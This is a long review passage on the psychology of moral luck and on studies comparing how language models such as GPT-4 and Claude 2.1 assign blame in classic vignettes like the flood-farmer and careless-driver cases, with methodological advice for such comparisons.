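Nobes and colleagues varied the agent's negligence as well as the outcome, in a story that psychologists have used since the 1980s. Peter Garmess comes home early and hears noises upstairs, though he knows that his wife and daughter are away. He takes a gun, sees a shadow move in his daughter's room, and shoots and kills a man named Drake. Drake is a burglar in some versions and an innocent visitor in others. When Alicke and Davis used the story in 1989, the average blame rating on a scale from 0 to 10 was 3.61 if Drake was a burglar and 5.78 if he was innocent.

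In the first of two experiments by Nobes and colleagues, 300 mostly British participants read that Garmess used either a gun or a baseball bat. They blamed him 1.1 points more on the same scale when he killed the innocent man than when he killed the burglar. Perceived negligence more than accounted for this difference. With negligence and intention held constant, participants blamed him slightly less for killing the innocent man.

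The second experiment, with 241 participants, included a version in which Garmess carries no weapon and only calls out. Drake is startled and falls down the stairs. If Drake is the innocent visitor, he hits his head and dies, and if he is the burglar, he runs off unharmed. Participants rated Garmess's negligence at 7.0 out of 10 when he had a gun, 5.1 with a bat and 1.3 when he was unarmed. The outcome explained 31% of the variation in blame in the gun version and 18% in the bat version. In the unarmed version it explained 3%, which was not statistically significant, and participants blamed Garmess little whether or not Drake died.

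The unarmed Garmess is the closest match in these experiments to the careful driver whose brakes fail. The responses to his case suggest that people mostly excuse an agent who did nothing careless, even after a death. But only about 80 people read this version, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis had found a small effect in 2004, when participants blamed an unarmed Garmess slightly but significantly more for the death of an innocent man than for the death of a burglar.

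People assume an agent was careless when they aren't told how careful the agent was. In a 2022 study that Nobes and colleagues describe, Nobes and Martin told participants about a woman who drives through a pile of leaves with two children hidden in it. Participants thought she was equally negligent whether they read that she was negligent or read nothing about how carefully she drove. A researcher who wants to describe a blameless agent therefore has to state the precautions the agent took.

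### Agents who had no alternative

The careful driver lacked control only over the result, but other agents lack control over the act itself. Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2006) wrote a story about a man whose kidnappers give him a "compliance drug" that makes it impossible to disobey orders, then order him to do something immoral. *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (Nichols and Knobe, 2007) reports that participants held the man more responsible in the version where he had wanted to do it all along than in the version where he was unwilling. This fits Frankfurt's view that a constraint excuses people only if they act because of it. But the ratings were low in both versions, so the drug seems to have mostly excused the man even when he was willing. Participants were asked about responsibility, and their answers may not carry over to blame.

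Martin and Cushman (2016) studied a milder constraint in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*. A doctor can give a patient either a treatment with a 66% chance of full recovery or one with a 33% chance. If the patient does not recover, the doctor can publish a prestigious paper, so he has a selfish reason to choose the worse treatment. He chooses the better one, and it fails. In another version, the patient is allergic to the worse treatment, so the doctor has to use the better one, which also fails.

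People assigned more punishment to the doctor who had a choice than to the one who had none, even though his choice showed good intentions. Across four stories of this kind, with 645 participants, the average punishment on a scale from 1 to 9 was 2.93 for agents who chose freely and 2.43 for agents who had no choice. The effect was small (Cohen's d = 0.22), but Martin and Cushman found it in three further experiments, with values between 0.17 and 0.26.

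The researchers argue that people punish agents who had a choice more because they see them as more of a cause of the harm. In the next experiment, which began with 1,517 people, participants rated the agent with a choice as more of a cause than the agent without one (3.64 against 2.93 out of 9), but not as significantly more intent on causing the harm. In a later version, the only alternative was a placebo that could not have helped. Agents who could have chosen it still received slightly more punishment, so the effect does not depend entirely on people thinking that another choice might have saved the patient.

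In their last experiment, 812 people rated either punishment or moral character. Agents who chose freely received more punishment than those who did not (2.53 against 2.18) but better character ratings, and the effect on character was larger (0.55). Martin and Cushman argue that this result counts against explaining moral luck by a general bad feeling about the agent or by hindsight bias, since either should have lowered the character ratings too. They call their evidence on causation circumstantial. They did not run a mediation analysis, because judging someone harshly can itself make that person seem more of a cause.

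In the raw ratings, 1 meant no punishment at all, so the agents without a choice received 1.43 points on average for harm that they had no better way of avoiding. This departs modestly from the control principle. The average does not show whether most participants wanted a little punishment or a few wanted a lot. Martin and Cushman left the question of whether blame follows the same pattern to later research.

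### Agents in a determined world

If earlier events cause every decision, then nobody could have decided otherwise, given the past. Incompatibilists think this rules out moral responsibility, and compatibilists disagree. Nichols and Knobe found that undergraduates at the University of Utah could give either answer about the same description of such a world. The students read about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including decisions, and Universe B, where human decisions are the only exception. Over 90% thought our own universe is more like B.

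Some students then considered whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for what they did, and 86% of them said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible. When the story was just a single sentence about Bill stabbing his family, the figure was 50%, still far above the 14% who said that people in Universe A could be fully responsible in general.

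The story about Bill is more specific and more upsetting than the general question. To separate these effects, Nichols and Knobe compared two specific men in Universe A, one who rapes a stranger and one who cheats on his taxes. A clear majority said that the rapist could be fully responsible, but most said that the tax cheat could not. In Universe B, most people said that both men could be fully responsible. Nichols and Knobe tentatively conclude that strong emotion stops people from applying a theory of responsibility that they otherwise hold. They also consider that emotion may be part of how people normally assign responsibility, and that the theory people express when they answer the general question may have little influence on their judgements. The experiment does not isolate emotion completely, because rape is more serious than tax fraud as well as more upsetting.

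Other researchers have found compatibilist answers without describing a murder or a rape. Nahmias and colleagues (2005) told people about a supercomputer that correctly predicts, twenty years before a man is born, that he will rob a bank at a particular time. 83% said he was morally blameworthy for the robbery. But the story emphasizes that the robbery was predictable more than that it was inevitable, and some philosophers think predictability threatens free will less.

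Most people reject moral luck in outcomes as a general principle, and most also reject it for Anna and Beth when they see both. Judgments about determinism are different, because people's general principle conflicts with their verdict on a particular person.

### Does the wish to blame come first?

Two psychological models put the steps of blaming in opposite orders. In Mark Alicke's culpable control model, a harmful outcome makes people want to blame someone. They then see the agent as more negligent and more in control than the facts warrant, because this justifies the blame. In the path model of Bertram Malle and his colleagues, blame comes last. People ask whether the agent caused the harm and meant to. If the harm was unintended, they ask whether the agent should have prevented it and whether the agent could have. To prevent the harm, the agent must have been able to foresee it and have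 had the physical means to stop it.

On the path model, people should not blame the careful driver, who could not have foreseen the brake failure, whereas on Alicke's model the child's injury should increase blame even though the driver was not negligent. The results for Garmess favour Malle's path model. When he was unarmed, the death had no detectable effect on how much participants blamed him. Participants also judged the same death more harshly when he had used a gun than when he had been unarmed, which is hard to explain if negligence is only a justification that people add afterwards. Nobes and colleagues also cite Malle's observation that outcome effects are often modest. Robbennolt (2000) pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame.

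Other results are easier to explain on Alicke's model, including the small effect that Mazzocco and colleagues found for an unarmed Garmess and the blame that remained after an expert had fixed the risk of a flood at 5%. The remaining blame could also have a cause that neither model covers. An experiment by Lerner and colleagues (1998), which Nichols and Knobe describe, supports Alicke's model more directly. Some participants watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager and others watched abstract shapes. In what they took to be a separate study, those who had seen the bully held careless people more responsible for unrelated accidents. Both groups judged the same accidents, so anger from the film must have affected the judgement.

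On balance, the evidence supports the path model for most blame of accidental harm, though emotion also has some influence. Nobes and colleagues accept that negligence may raise blame and that blame may also raise perceived negligence.

Neither model predicts the results for punishment. In the second Garmess experiment, participants gave severe punishments only if Garmess was negligent and an innocent man had died. If the burglar escaped unharmed, they assigned little or no punishment, even when they considered Garmess careless and blameworthy. Fiery Cushman's two-process model comes closer. In this model, people judge mental states by one process and responsibility for causing harm by another, and punishment depends on both. But Cushman expected blame to follow the same pattern as punishment, whereas in these experiments it mostly followed the pattern of wrongness judgements.

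### What "human bias" can mean

Kneer and Skoczeń define a bias as a tendency to depart systematically from some standard, so a judgement can be biased by one standard and not by another. Their standard is what people say when they see both the lucky and the unlucky agent. Most people then blame the two equally, so the extra blame an unlucky agent receives when judged alone is a bias. The extra punishment is not a bias, because about half of people still want it after comparing the agents. Its size may be partly a bias, though, since it then roughly halves.

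This standard assumes that people judge better when they compare. Someone who accepts moral luck could object that comparing the agents draws attention to how alike they are and away from the death. The method also doesn't settle what people really think about determinism, where their judgments about a general principle conflict with their judgments about a particular case.

The wording of the blame question also matters. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy Anna was for leaving her son alone. In 2008, Cushman asked how much blame an agent deserved, and found that outcomes affected the answers much as they affected punishment. Nobes and colleagues suggest that his participants may have been thinking of blame for the result. A reckless driver who hits nobody is to blame for driving recklessly, but not for a death. A person's answers could therefore depend heavily on the outcome for Cushman's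 question and not at all for Kneer and Machery's, without being inconsistent.

These findings also may not apply to people everywhere, because most of the participants were American or British. Even those two groups differed. British participants in the first Garmess experiment blamed him more in every condition than Mazzocco's American participants had, perhaps because guns are much rarer in Britain. McNamara and colleagues (2019) found that Yasawan people in Fiji judged accidental harms more severely than failed attempts to cause harm. Nobes and colleagues suspect that the Yasawans were reacting to carelessness, which the study did not measure.

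A fair comparison between people and a language model must use the same format as well as the same question. If the model reads about one driver per session, the human baseline should come from people who read about one driver, and their blame would typically depend moderately on the outcome. If the prompt describes both drivers, the baseline should come from people who read about both, most of whom would rate the drivers the same. A model that blamed the unlucky driver more in that format would respond as only a minority of people do, even if its ratings matched the human average.

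## Giving models the scenarios used with people

Almeida and colleagues compared models with people in both of these formats. Two of the eight studies they repeated were Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments with the strawberry farmer who does without flood barriers. In one experiment, each respondent read only one ending, in which either no flood came or a flood killed three people. In the other, each respondent read both endings and rated the farmer twice. The models, all from 2023, were GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. Because the farmer took an avoidable risk, her story tests the outcome effect, not whether people are blamed for what they could not control.

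### The flood with one ending

Before learning the ending, each model estimated how likely a flood was, as the human participants had done. The researchers then revealed the ending, kept the model's estimate in the conversation and asked it to rate the probability of a flood, how much reason the farmer had to expect one, her recklessness, negligence and blame, and the punishment she deserved.

GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave higher ratings on all six questions when people had died. Their effect sizes (Cohen's d) ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, compared with at most 0.83 among people. On blame, the effect was 4.47 for Claude 2.1 and 0.56 for people. Giving an early estimate of the risk did not stop the models from changing it later. GPT-4's estimates, for example, differed significantly between the two groups of sessions only after the ending was known.

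Gemini Pro seems to be an exception, because only its two probability ratings changed significantly with the ending. But it gave usable answers in just 28 of 100 sessions, about 14 per ending, which is too few to reliably detect an effect as large as the one in people. Almeida and colleagues also suspect that the model was not responding properly to the task.

So far, the models seem to exaggerate the human pattern. When the flood killed people, the models judged the flood more probable and the farmer more negligent. They also blamed the farmer more, as people do.

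### The flood with both endings

Most people who read both endings blame the farmer equally in each. GPT-4 assigned her more blame and more punishment when people died, even though it put the probability of a flood at 50% for both endings in all 99 usable sessions. Its ratings of her recklessness and negligence did not differ significantly between the endings.

The difference was also very consistent across sessions. Almeida and colleagues report a t statistic above 35.9 for both blame and punishment. If they used the usual test for paired ratings, the average gap between the two ratings was at least 3.6 times the standard deviation of the gaps. For any distribution, that would mean the farmer received more blame for the fatal ending in more than nine in ten sessions. By contrast, over 60% of people gave her exactly the same rating for both endings.

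Hindsight bias cannot explain this result, because the ending did not change GPT-4's estimate of the risk. The model rated two farmers as equally negligent but blamed the unlucky one more. That judgment violates the control principle, though Moore and Otsuka would defend it.

Claude 2.1 also departed from the human pattern. The table gives the effect of the ending on its ratings, as Cohen's d.

| Rating by Claude 2.1 | One ending shown | Both endings shown |
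|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect a flood | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

When the prompt included both endings, the ending affected Claude 2.1's ratings of the farmer's conduct much less and its ratings of her blame more. In people, seeing both endings reduces the effect on blame, to 0.49 in this story. Llama 2 showed larger effects than before on every question except the farmer's reason to expect a flood. Only Gemini Pro's blame ratings did not differ significantly between the endings, and it again gave few usable answers (27).

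When a prompt contains two nearly identical stories, some people may take the similarity as a hint to be consistent, while a model may continue the text with the contrast that the two endings suggest. The experiment cannot test this explanation. It does show that comparing the two agents, which leads most people to follow the control principle, did not have the same effect on GPT-4, Claude 2.1 or Llama 2.

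### An outcome that would have happened anyway

Another of the eight studies comes closer to describing someone without control, though its question was about causation, not blame. Billy and Suzy both arrive at a room at 9am and set off a motion detector. Their boss has told Suzy to come and, in some versions, has told Billy not to. In one arrangement, the detector needs two people to trigger it, so the alarm would have stayed silent if Billy had stayed away. In the other, one person is enough, so Suzy would have set off the alarm anyway and Billy could not have prevented it.

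When the detector needs two people to set it off, respondents agree more strongly that Billy caused the alarm if he broke the rule, and all four models showed the same tendency. When one person is enough, respondents rate Billy as less of a cause if he broke the rule than if he was allowed to come. The psychologists who designed the study think that a broken rule makes people imagine what would have happened if the agent had kept it, and in this case the alarm would have gone off anyway.

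GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still rated Billy as more of a cause when he broke the rule (d = 1.2 and 0.71). The effects for Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 were in the same direction as in people, but small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 therefore seems to have given weight to Billy's wrongdoing even where obedience would have changed nothing. Judgements of blame normally depend on judgements of causation, so a model that does this might also blame rule-breakers for harm they could not have prevented. The causation ratings cannot establish this, however, because Billy did deserve some criticism for disobeying.

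### How well the models matched people overall

GPT-4 was usually the closest of the four models to people. Almeida and colleagues averaged the answers in each condition and correlated each model's averages with the human ones. For GPT-4, the correlation was 0.96 in a study of when deception is permissible, 0.92 in a study of rule-breaking and 0.84 for the flood with one ending. It was lower for causation (0.68) and consent (0.58, not statistically significant).

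The flood scenario with both endings produced some of the highest correlations between models and people, including 0.96 for GPT-4, even though the models' blame ratings for it were very different from people's. This is probably partly because some questions used a scale from 0 to 100 and others a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were apparently compared without conversion, since the human answers had an average standard deviation of 9.99, which is impossible on a 7-point scale. Without conversion, two sets of answers will correlate well if both have large numbers for percentages and small numbers for everything else.

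In the consent study, the models reversed the human effect. People rated consent as slightly more valid when someone was able to think a decision through but did not (6.38) than when the person did (5.98). All three models in the comparison rated consent as less valid when the person had not thought the decision through. Their answers fit what the study's designers call the received view in philosophy, law and medical ethics, that consent has to be autonomous. This result resembles the "textbook" pattern that Hosseini and colleagues saw in judgements about patients, and it counts against the idea that models simply copy or exaggerate ordinary opinion.

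### Large effects and small spreads

Part of the exaggeration arises because the models' ratings varied less than people's, which makes Cohen's d larger for the same gap in scale points. In the flood experiment with one ending, the standard deviation within a condition averaged 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. With the models' smaller spread, the human gap in blame would have produced an effect of about 1.0 instead of 0.56.

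Claude 2.1's effect was 4.47. If the gap between its blame ratings had been the same size as the human gap, the spread of its ratings would have had to be about an eighth of the human spread to produce that effect. The models' spread was on average a little over half the human spread, so Claude 2.1's gap in scale points was probably also larger than the human one. Almeida and colleagues likewise conclude that reduced variance only partly explains the exaggeration.

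Models exaggerate a difference in people's judgements of the company chairman who cares only about profit. When his programme harms the environment, 82% of people say he harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helps the environment, only 23% say he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro answered "yes" in every session about harm and "no" in every session about help. The gap between the two versions was therefore 100 percentage points for the models, compared with 59 for people.

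None of GPT-4's sessions about harm ended in "no". If its probability of answering "yes" had matched the human share, about 18 in every 100 would have, and even more at the temperature of 1.2 that the researchers used, since a higher temperature makes unlikely answers more frequent. A hundred sessions with GPT-4 are therefore more like one person answering the same question a hundred times than a crowd with differing opinions. Park and colleagues had earlier called this the "correct answer" effect, because a GPT-3 model answered some contested moral and political questions almost as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2.

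In the study of rule-breaking, however, the models' answers varied nearly as much as people's, with an average standard deviation of 1.36 for the models and 1.58 for people. The spread also depends on the temperature, a setting that researchers choose. After a few trials with each model, Almeida and colleagues ran Gemini Pro at 0.95 and Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 at 0.85. They note that the same temperature can affect models differently. If raising the temperature widened the spread, that would not be evidence that a model represents more of the range of human opinion.

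Almeida and colleagues suspect that something in the models' shared architecture causes the exaggeration. But all four models were also trained on human feedback, so the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

They also consider what would happen if developers treated the outcome effect as a bias and trained a model to reduce it. At first the model's answers would become more like people's, because its effect started out larger than theirs. A developer who watched only the correlation with human answers would stop once the two effects were equal, because further reduction would make the model less like people, even though it would bring the model closer to the control principle.

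### Human drivers, machine drivers and falling trees

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge a driverless car more harshly than a human driver for the same crash, as people tend to do. In their first study, they gave the models a news report in Chinese about a car that a human and an automated system take turns driving. Depending on the version, either the human or the system causes a crash that kills a pedestrian. They held about 90 chat sessions per model for each version, mostly in July and August 2023, and compared the answers with those that 325 Chinese participants had given to Liu and Du in 2022. Ratings ran from 1 to 10.

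| Rating | Machine driver | Human driver | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, people | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Blame, GPT-4 | 9.01 | 8.30 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Causing the death, people | 7.90 | 7.22 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Causing the death, GPT-4 | 9.73 | 9.32 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

By Cohen's d, GPT-4 exaggerated the human bias on both questions. In scale points, it exaggerated only the bias in blame, by 0.21. Its gap on causation was smaller than the human gap, but its d was twice the human d because its ratings were clustered near the top of the scale. A d on its own is therefore poor evidence that a model is more biased than people, although the flood effects are too large for clustering alone to explain.

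GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between the drivers on either question. This may reflect its many neutral answers, which bring the two averages closer together, rather than greater fairness. It answered with a neutral 5 in 23.6% of cases, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4.

The machine driver in this study had some control, because the question about blame covered "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", and a manufacturer can test a system and correct its faults. Someone who follows the control principle could reasonably blame a company more for a defective product than a person for a lapse at the wheel. Chu and colleagues suggest that the harsher judgement could be a prejudice, but that it could also reflect reasonable doubts about a new technology, or a higher standard for machines that do not share our biological limits.

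Their second study used four accidents that were closer to pure bad luck, which Hidalgo and colleagues had written for an American survey. In two of them, a pedestrian or a dog runs in front of the car, and in the other two a falling tree sets off the accident. The driver, human or machine, makes no error. The researchers planned 260 sessions for each model and type of crash, this time in English. They asked the models how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the driver's action was, and whether the driver was responsible for it. GPT-4 rated the machine's action as more harmful and more wrong than the same action by a human driver. GPT-3.5 again did not show the bias consistently.

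A machine might have been able to brake sooner than a human when someone ran into the road, so it might have had more control. That is harder to argue when a tree fell. If neither driver could have avoided the accident, the control principle gives no reason to treat them differently, and GPT-4's harsher ratings for the machine depart from it. However, those ratings were of wrongness, and the study did not ask for ratings of blame. The difference between the two drivers also does not show how harshly GPT-4 judged a human who was merely unlucky.

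For their third study, the researchers wrote a new crash scenario and gave it to both models and to new human participants. This time GPT-3.5 showed the bias, as did GPT-4 and the people.

### Stories the models may have met in training

Chu and colleagues wrote the new crash because a model may have been trained on the old ones. Its training text is likely to include psychology papers, with their vignettes and results. A model trained on the finding that most people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally could repeat that answer without responding to the features of the story. Its agreement with people would then reveal little about how it would judge an unfamiliar case.

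The two studies that Almeida and colleagues consider most exposed to this problem are the chairman story, from 2003, and a widely used questionnaire about moral values. The models' answers to both were close to people's and varied little. But GPT-4 also matched people well on the deception stories, which came from an unpublished manuscript, and on the flood story, which Kneer and Skoczeń had published only in 2023. These results, together with those from the newly written crash story, suggest that a model can give the typical human response to a story without having memorised it.

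Familiar scenarios can make a model look more capable than it is. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard ethical vignettes, the models generally did better than the non-experts at tasks such as identifying the morally relevant features and weighing them. On newly written scenarios, the non-experts generally did better. However, the new scenarios also mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, which may have caused the models more difficulty than the novelty did.

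It is unclear how familiarity with these scenarios would affect a model's answers about the control principle. A model that recognises the flood story may reproduce the outcome effect that Kneer and Skoczeń reported. A model that recognises the two drivers from the philosophy of moral luck was probably also trained on many pages arguing that they are equally to blame. Philosophers have argued both sides of Frankfurt's story about Jones and Black for decades. Researchers who want to know how a model judges people who lacked control should therefore write new cases with the same structure, changing the setting as well as the names. For example, they could replace a driver whose brakes fail with a surgeon whose sterile instruments have an undetectable fault.

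### Models that prefer inaction and answer "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied decisions and advice in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, but their results affect how to ask a model about blame. They gave dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that they compared the answers with those of 285 people from a representative US sample. According to PsyPost, they used 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the common good.

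In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction even more strongly than people did. Omission bias is a preference for harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from acting. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", which people did not.

This bias in advice may not carry over to blame. If it does, models should be lenient with agents who cause harm by failing to do something, as many agents in the standard scenarios do. The mother leaves the bathroom, the toymaker does not test the paint, and the farmer does not build the barriers. A researcher could then mistake leniency towards omissions for attention to what the agent could control. One safeguard is to pair each omission with an action that carries the same risk, such as a farmer removing existing barriers.

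The tendency to answer "no" is a more direct problem. A model asked about the careful driver whose brakes fail might answer "no" both to "Is the driver to blame?" and to "Is the driver free of blame?" The first answer alone would seem to follow the control principle, but given the second, neither answer shows whether the model blames the driver.

Asking the question both ways makes it possible to measure the bias toward answering "no". Suppose a model answers "yes, to blame" in 20% of sessions and "yes, free of blame" in 50%. Without the bias, the two figures should total 100%, but they total 70%, so the bias has lowered the total by 30 points. If the bias affects both questions equally, it has lowered each figure by 15 points, and the better estimate is that the model blames the driver in 35% of sessions. A researcher who asked only one of the questions would have reported blame in 20% or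 50% of sessions.

This problem affects comparisons between two drivers less, because the habit lowers the share of "yes" answers for both. The habit can still hide an outcome effect if it pushes both shares close to zero. Rating scales avoid the words "yes" and "no", but they can produce other habits, such as GPT-3.5's neutral fives.

The habit is stronger in some cases than in others. When Almeida and colleagues asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro answered "yes" in every session. These models were older and were judging someone else's conduct, and either difference could explain the contrast with the dilemmas.

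### Reaching the same verdict in another way

A model can agree with people and still arrive at its answers differently, as the study of rule-breaking shows most clearly. Flanagan and colleagues had asked law students whether someone broke a rule, such as a speed limit, and varied both the rule's wording and its purpose. The students were more likely to see a violation when the person defeated the rule's purpose, but only if that purpose was morally good. This difference disappeared once the researchers took into account whether the students thought the person had done a bad thing, so personal disapproval seemed to explain it.

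GPT-4 reproduced the students' pattern closely, with a correlation of 0.92. But when Almeida and colleagues accounted for the model's ratings of the person's conduct, the difference between good and bad purposes remained, as it did for Claude 2.1. In both models, the purpose of the rule seemed to affect the verdict separately from any disapproval of the conduct.

The bias against driverless cars raises the same doubt. Liu and Du think people have this bias partly because a crash caused by a machine provokes stronger negative feelings. GPT-4 also rated its own "negative feeling" higher after such a crash, at 8.95 against 8.35 on the 10-point scale. In other sessions, the chatbots replied that a language model has no genuine emotions. Chu and colleagues therefore propose that the bias has different causes in people and in models. GPT-4 may have learned from human text which accidents go with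 strong words and high ratings.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) addresses the related possibility that models may judge an act as people do but attribute different motives to the person who performed it. Similarly, a model that matches people's blame judgments on the standard cases may differ from them on others. If an expert states the risk in advance, people who blame the farmer more after a flood because it now seems foreseeable will at least partly stop doing so, while a model that has learned to attach blame to deaths will continue. GPT-4's answers to the flood scenario with both endings look more like a learned link between deaths and blame, since its blame ratings changed while its estimate of the risk stayed at 50%.

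Asking a model to explain its answer does not establish why it gave that answer, because the explanation is also generated text. Almeida and colleagues told their models not to explain their answers and instead looked for patterns across conditions.

### Classic scenarios on newer models

Yu and colleagues tested 32 models, including several from 2025 and 2026, on scenarios adapted from classic research on attribution and on conflicts people described on Reddit. They did not repeat the flood experiments. The models assigned each agent one of four levels of blame (none, low, medium or high), and the researchers used the judgement of two experts in social psychology as the standard.

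Grok-4.3 did best on blame, choosing the experts' exact level for 60% of the questions. GPT-5-mini matched the experts on about 48%. These scores are low for cases that were supposed to be clear. The two experts agreed on 86.8% of all their judgements, and the researchers dropped every question on which they differed. A mechanical rule that combined the scenario's labelled features, such as whether the agent acted freely, scored 47%, though it had the advantage of being given those labels.

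Grok-4.3 and GPT-5-mini did better at ranking the agents within a story from most to least blameworthy. Their average correlations with the experts' ranking were 0.70 and 0.66. As with GPT-4 in 2023, the direction of the models' judgements was closer to people's than the size was.

GPT-5-mini matched the experts' level of blame for 37% of agents who lacked the practical means to prevent the harm and 55% of those who could have prevented it. Grok-4.3 scored nearly the same for both groups (58% and 61%), and Step-3.7-flash did better when control was absent (62% against 55%). Where the experts assigned no blame, any wrong answer was too harsh. In the other cases, the scores do not show whether a model blamed too much or too little. Yu and colleagues warn that the two groups also differ in their scenarios and in the experts' answers.

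Asking the models to reason step by step raised average accuracy only slightly, from 40.5% to 43.1% across all 32 models and both tasks. The models in the flood experiments had to answer with only numbers. This small gain gives little reason to expect that written reasoning by itself would have brought their ratings into line with people's.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (November 2026) found that model agents showed a human bias in a weaker form. Pairs of players shared a success or a failure, and each player then divided the credit or blame between the two. People claimed more of the credit than they accepted of the blame, by an average of 0.081, compared with 0.031 for the model agents. These are raw differences, so a narrow spread in the models' answers could not have distorted the comparison. Judging oneself and a partner is a different task from judging a stranger in a story,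 but the result shows that models do not always exaggerate the human biases they reproduce.

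## Which features of a story move a model's judgement

A result from the flood story may depend on that story's details. Researchers can reduce this dependence by collecting many stories, labelling each for features such as whether the harm was avoidable, and estimating how much each feature shifts a model's verdict. They can then compare features, for example to see whether avoidability shifts the verdict more than physical force does.

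### How to estimate the effect of a feature

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses 144 stories about causation from 20 cognitive science papers and 62 moral dilemmas from four others. For each story, 25 people in the US and UK answered a yes-or-no question. For the dilemmas, the question was whether an act was morally permissible, not how much blame the agent deserved.

In one dilemma, you are an explosives expert and notice a teenager who is about to set off a charge by accident. The explosion would bring a building down on you, the teenager and a crowd of spectators. He cannot hear you, but you can stop him by dropping a cinder block on his head, which will kill him. Of the people asked, 72% said this was permissible.

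The label that bears on control is avoidability. Harm counts as avoidable if it would not have happened unless the agent acted, and as inevitable if it would have happened anyway. The teenager's death is inevitable because the explosion would have killed him too. The other labels covered:

- whether the harm was a means to the good result or a side effect
- whether the agent used personal force
- whether the agent benefited
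- whether the agent intervened on the source of the danger, such as a runaway train, or on the people at risk

Nie and colleagues took the labels for the dilemmas from the psychologists who had written them. Two annotators labelled the causation stories, and their labels overlapped by 89%.

The effect of a feature is the average approval of stories that have it minus the average approval of stories that lack it. For avoidability, with *m* stories about inevitable harm and *n* about avoidable harm:

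Δ = (1/*m*) Σ *p*(inevitable stories) − (1/*n*) Σ *p*(avoidable stories)

Here *p* is the share of people who answer "yes" to a story, or the probability a model assigns to "yes". Suppose 72% and 60% of people approve of the act in two dilemmas where the harm is inevitable, and 50% and 34% approve in two where it is avoidable. The averages are 66% and 42%, so Δ is 0.24, which means approval is 24 percentage points higher when the harm is inevitable.

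The chat models did not report probabilities, so Nie and colleagues recorded 1 for "yes", 0 for "no" and 0.5 for "not sure". They used one answer per story because, in a trial that repeated a few stories ten times each, the answer to a given story never changed.

The subtraction can mislead if the two groups of stories differ in other ways. Imagine a judge who ignores avoidability and looks only at physical force, approving 40% of the time when the agent uses it and 80% of the time otherwise. In this invented set of ten stories, most of the inevitable harms happen to involve no physical force:

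| | Inevitable harm | Avoidable harm |
|---|---|---|
| No physical force | 4 stories, 80% approval | 1 story, 80% approval |
| Physical force | 1 story, 40% approval | 4 stories, 40% approval |
| Average approval | 72% | 48% |

The judge's Δ for avoidability is again 0.24, even though avoidability has no influence on the answers. Comparing stories within each row would expose the mistake, but that takes many stories. Five features with two values each make 32 combinations, so 62 dilemmas average fewer than two per combination.

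Researchers who generate their own stories can avoid the problem by assigning features at random, but Nie and colleagues used published stories and could not. They argue that the features should be close to random across papers that tested different theories, but accept that their selection may have biased the estimates. The argument is weaker for the dilemmas, which came from only four papers.

### Avoidable harm in the models of 2023

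Psychologists have found that people tend to judge harm less severely if it would have happened anyway. Three chat models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), Claude v1 and GPT-4, also judged harmful acts much more permissible when the harm was inevitable, and the effect was much larger than in the other models. Changing the prompt style considerably altered the weight of some other features but had little effect on this one.

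Alongside this result, the table shows two measures of how well the models matched people's verdicts on the dilemmas. To calculate agreement, Nie and colleagues labelled each story "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", with "ambiguous" meaning that 40% to 60% of answers were "yes". The last column leaves out the ambiguous stories and gives the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen act that people approve of as more permissible than one they reject. Guessing would score 0.5.

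| Model | Effect of inevitability | Agreement with people | Telling approved from rejected acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Large | 41.9% | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Large | 40.3% | 0.65 |
| Claude v1 | Large | 37.1% | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-002) | Smaller | 32.3% | 0.67 |
| Alpaca-7B | Smaller | 32.3% | 0.45 |
| GPT-3 (curie) | Smaller | 26.6% | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | Smaller | 20.2% | 0.61 |
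| GPT-3 (babbage) | Smaller | 18.5% | 0.43 |

All of these models are now out of date, and Anthropic had already closed access to Claude v1 by the time the paper appeared. Still, the result shows that chat models of that period could respond to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, across stories with quite different plots.

It is less clear that they were excusing people for a lack of control. The explosives expert fully controls whether to drop the block, but not whether the teenager survives. A judge might approve of dropping it simply by weighing harms and benefits, since the teenager loses little by dying moments earlier while many others live. A stronger test of the control principle would have judges rate how much blame the expert deserves if someone else forces the block out of the expert's hands.

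### Similar verdicts with different weights

The agreement scores are low even for the best model. People were divided on 29 of the 62 dilemmas, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%, higher than GPT-4. One that always answered "yes" would have scored 37.1%, the same as Claude v1.

A model can also agree with people more often while getting worse at telling acts apart. Nie and colleagues used an automatic search to find prompts that would bring davinci-002's judgements closer to people's. The best one began "James is a consequentialist", meaning someone who judges acts by their results. Agreement rose from 32.3% to 40.4%, but the model's score for telling approved acts from rejected ones fell from 0.67 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

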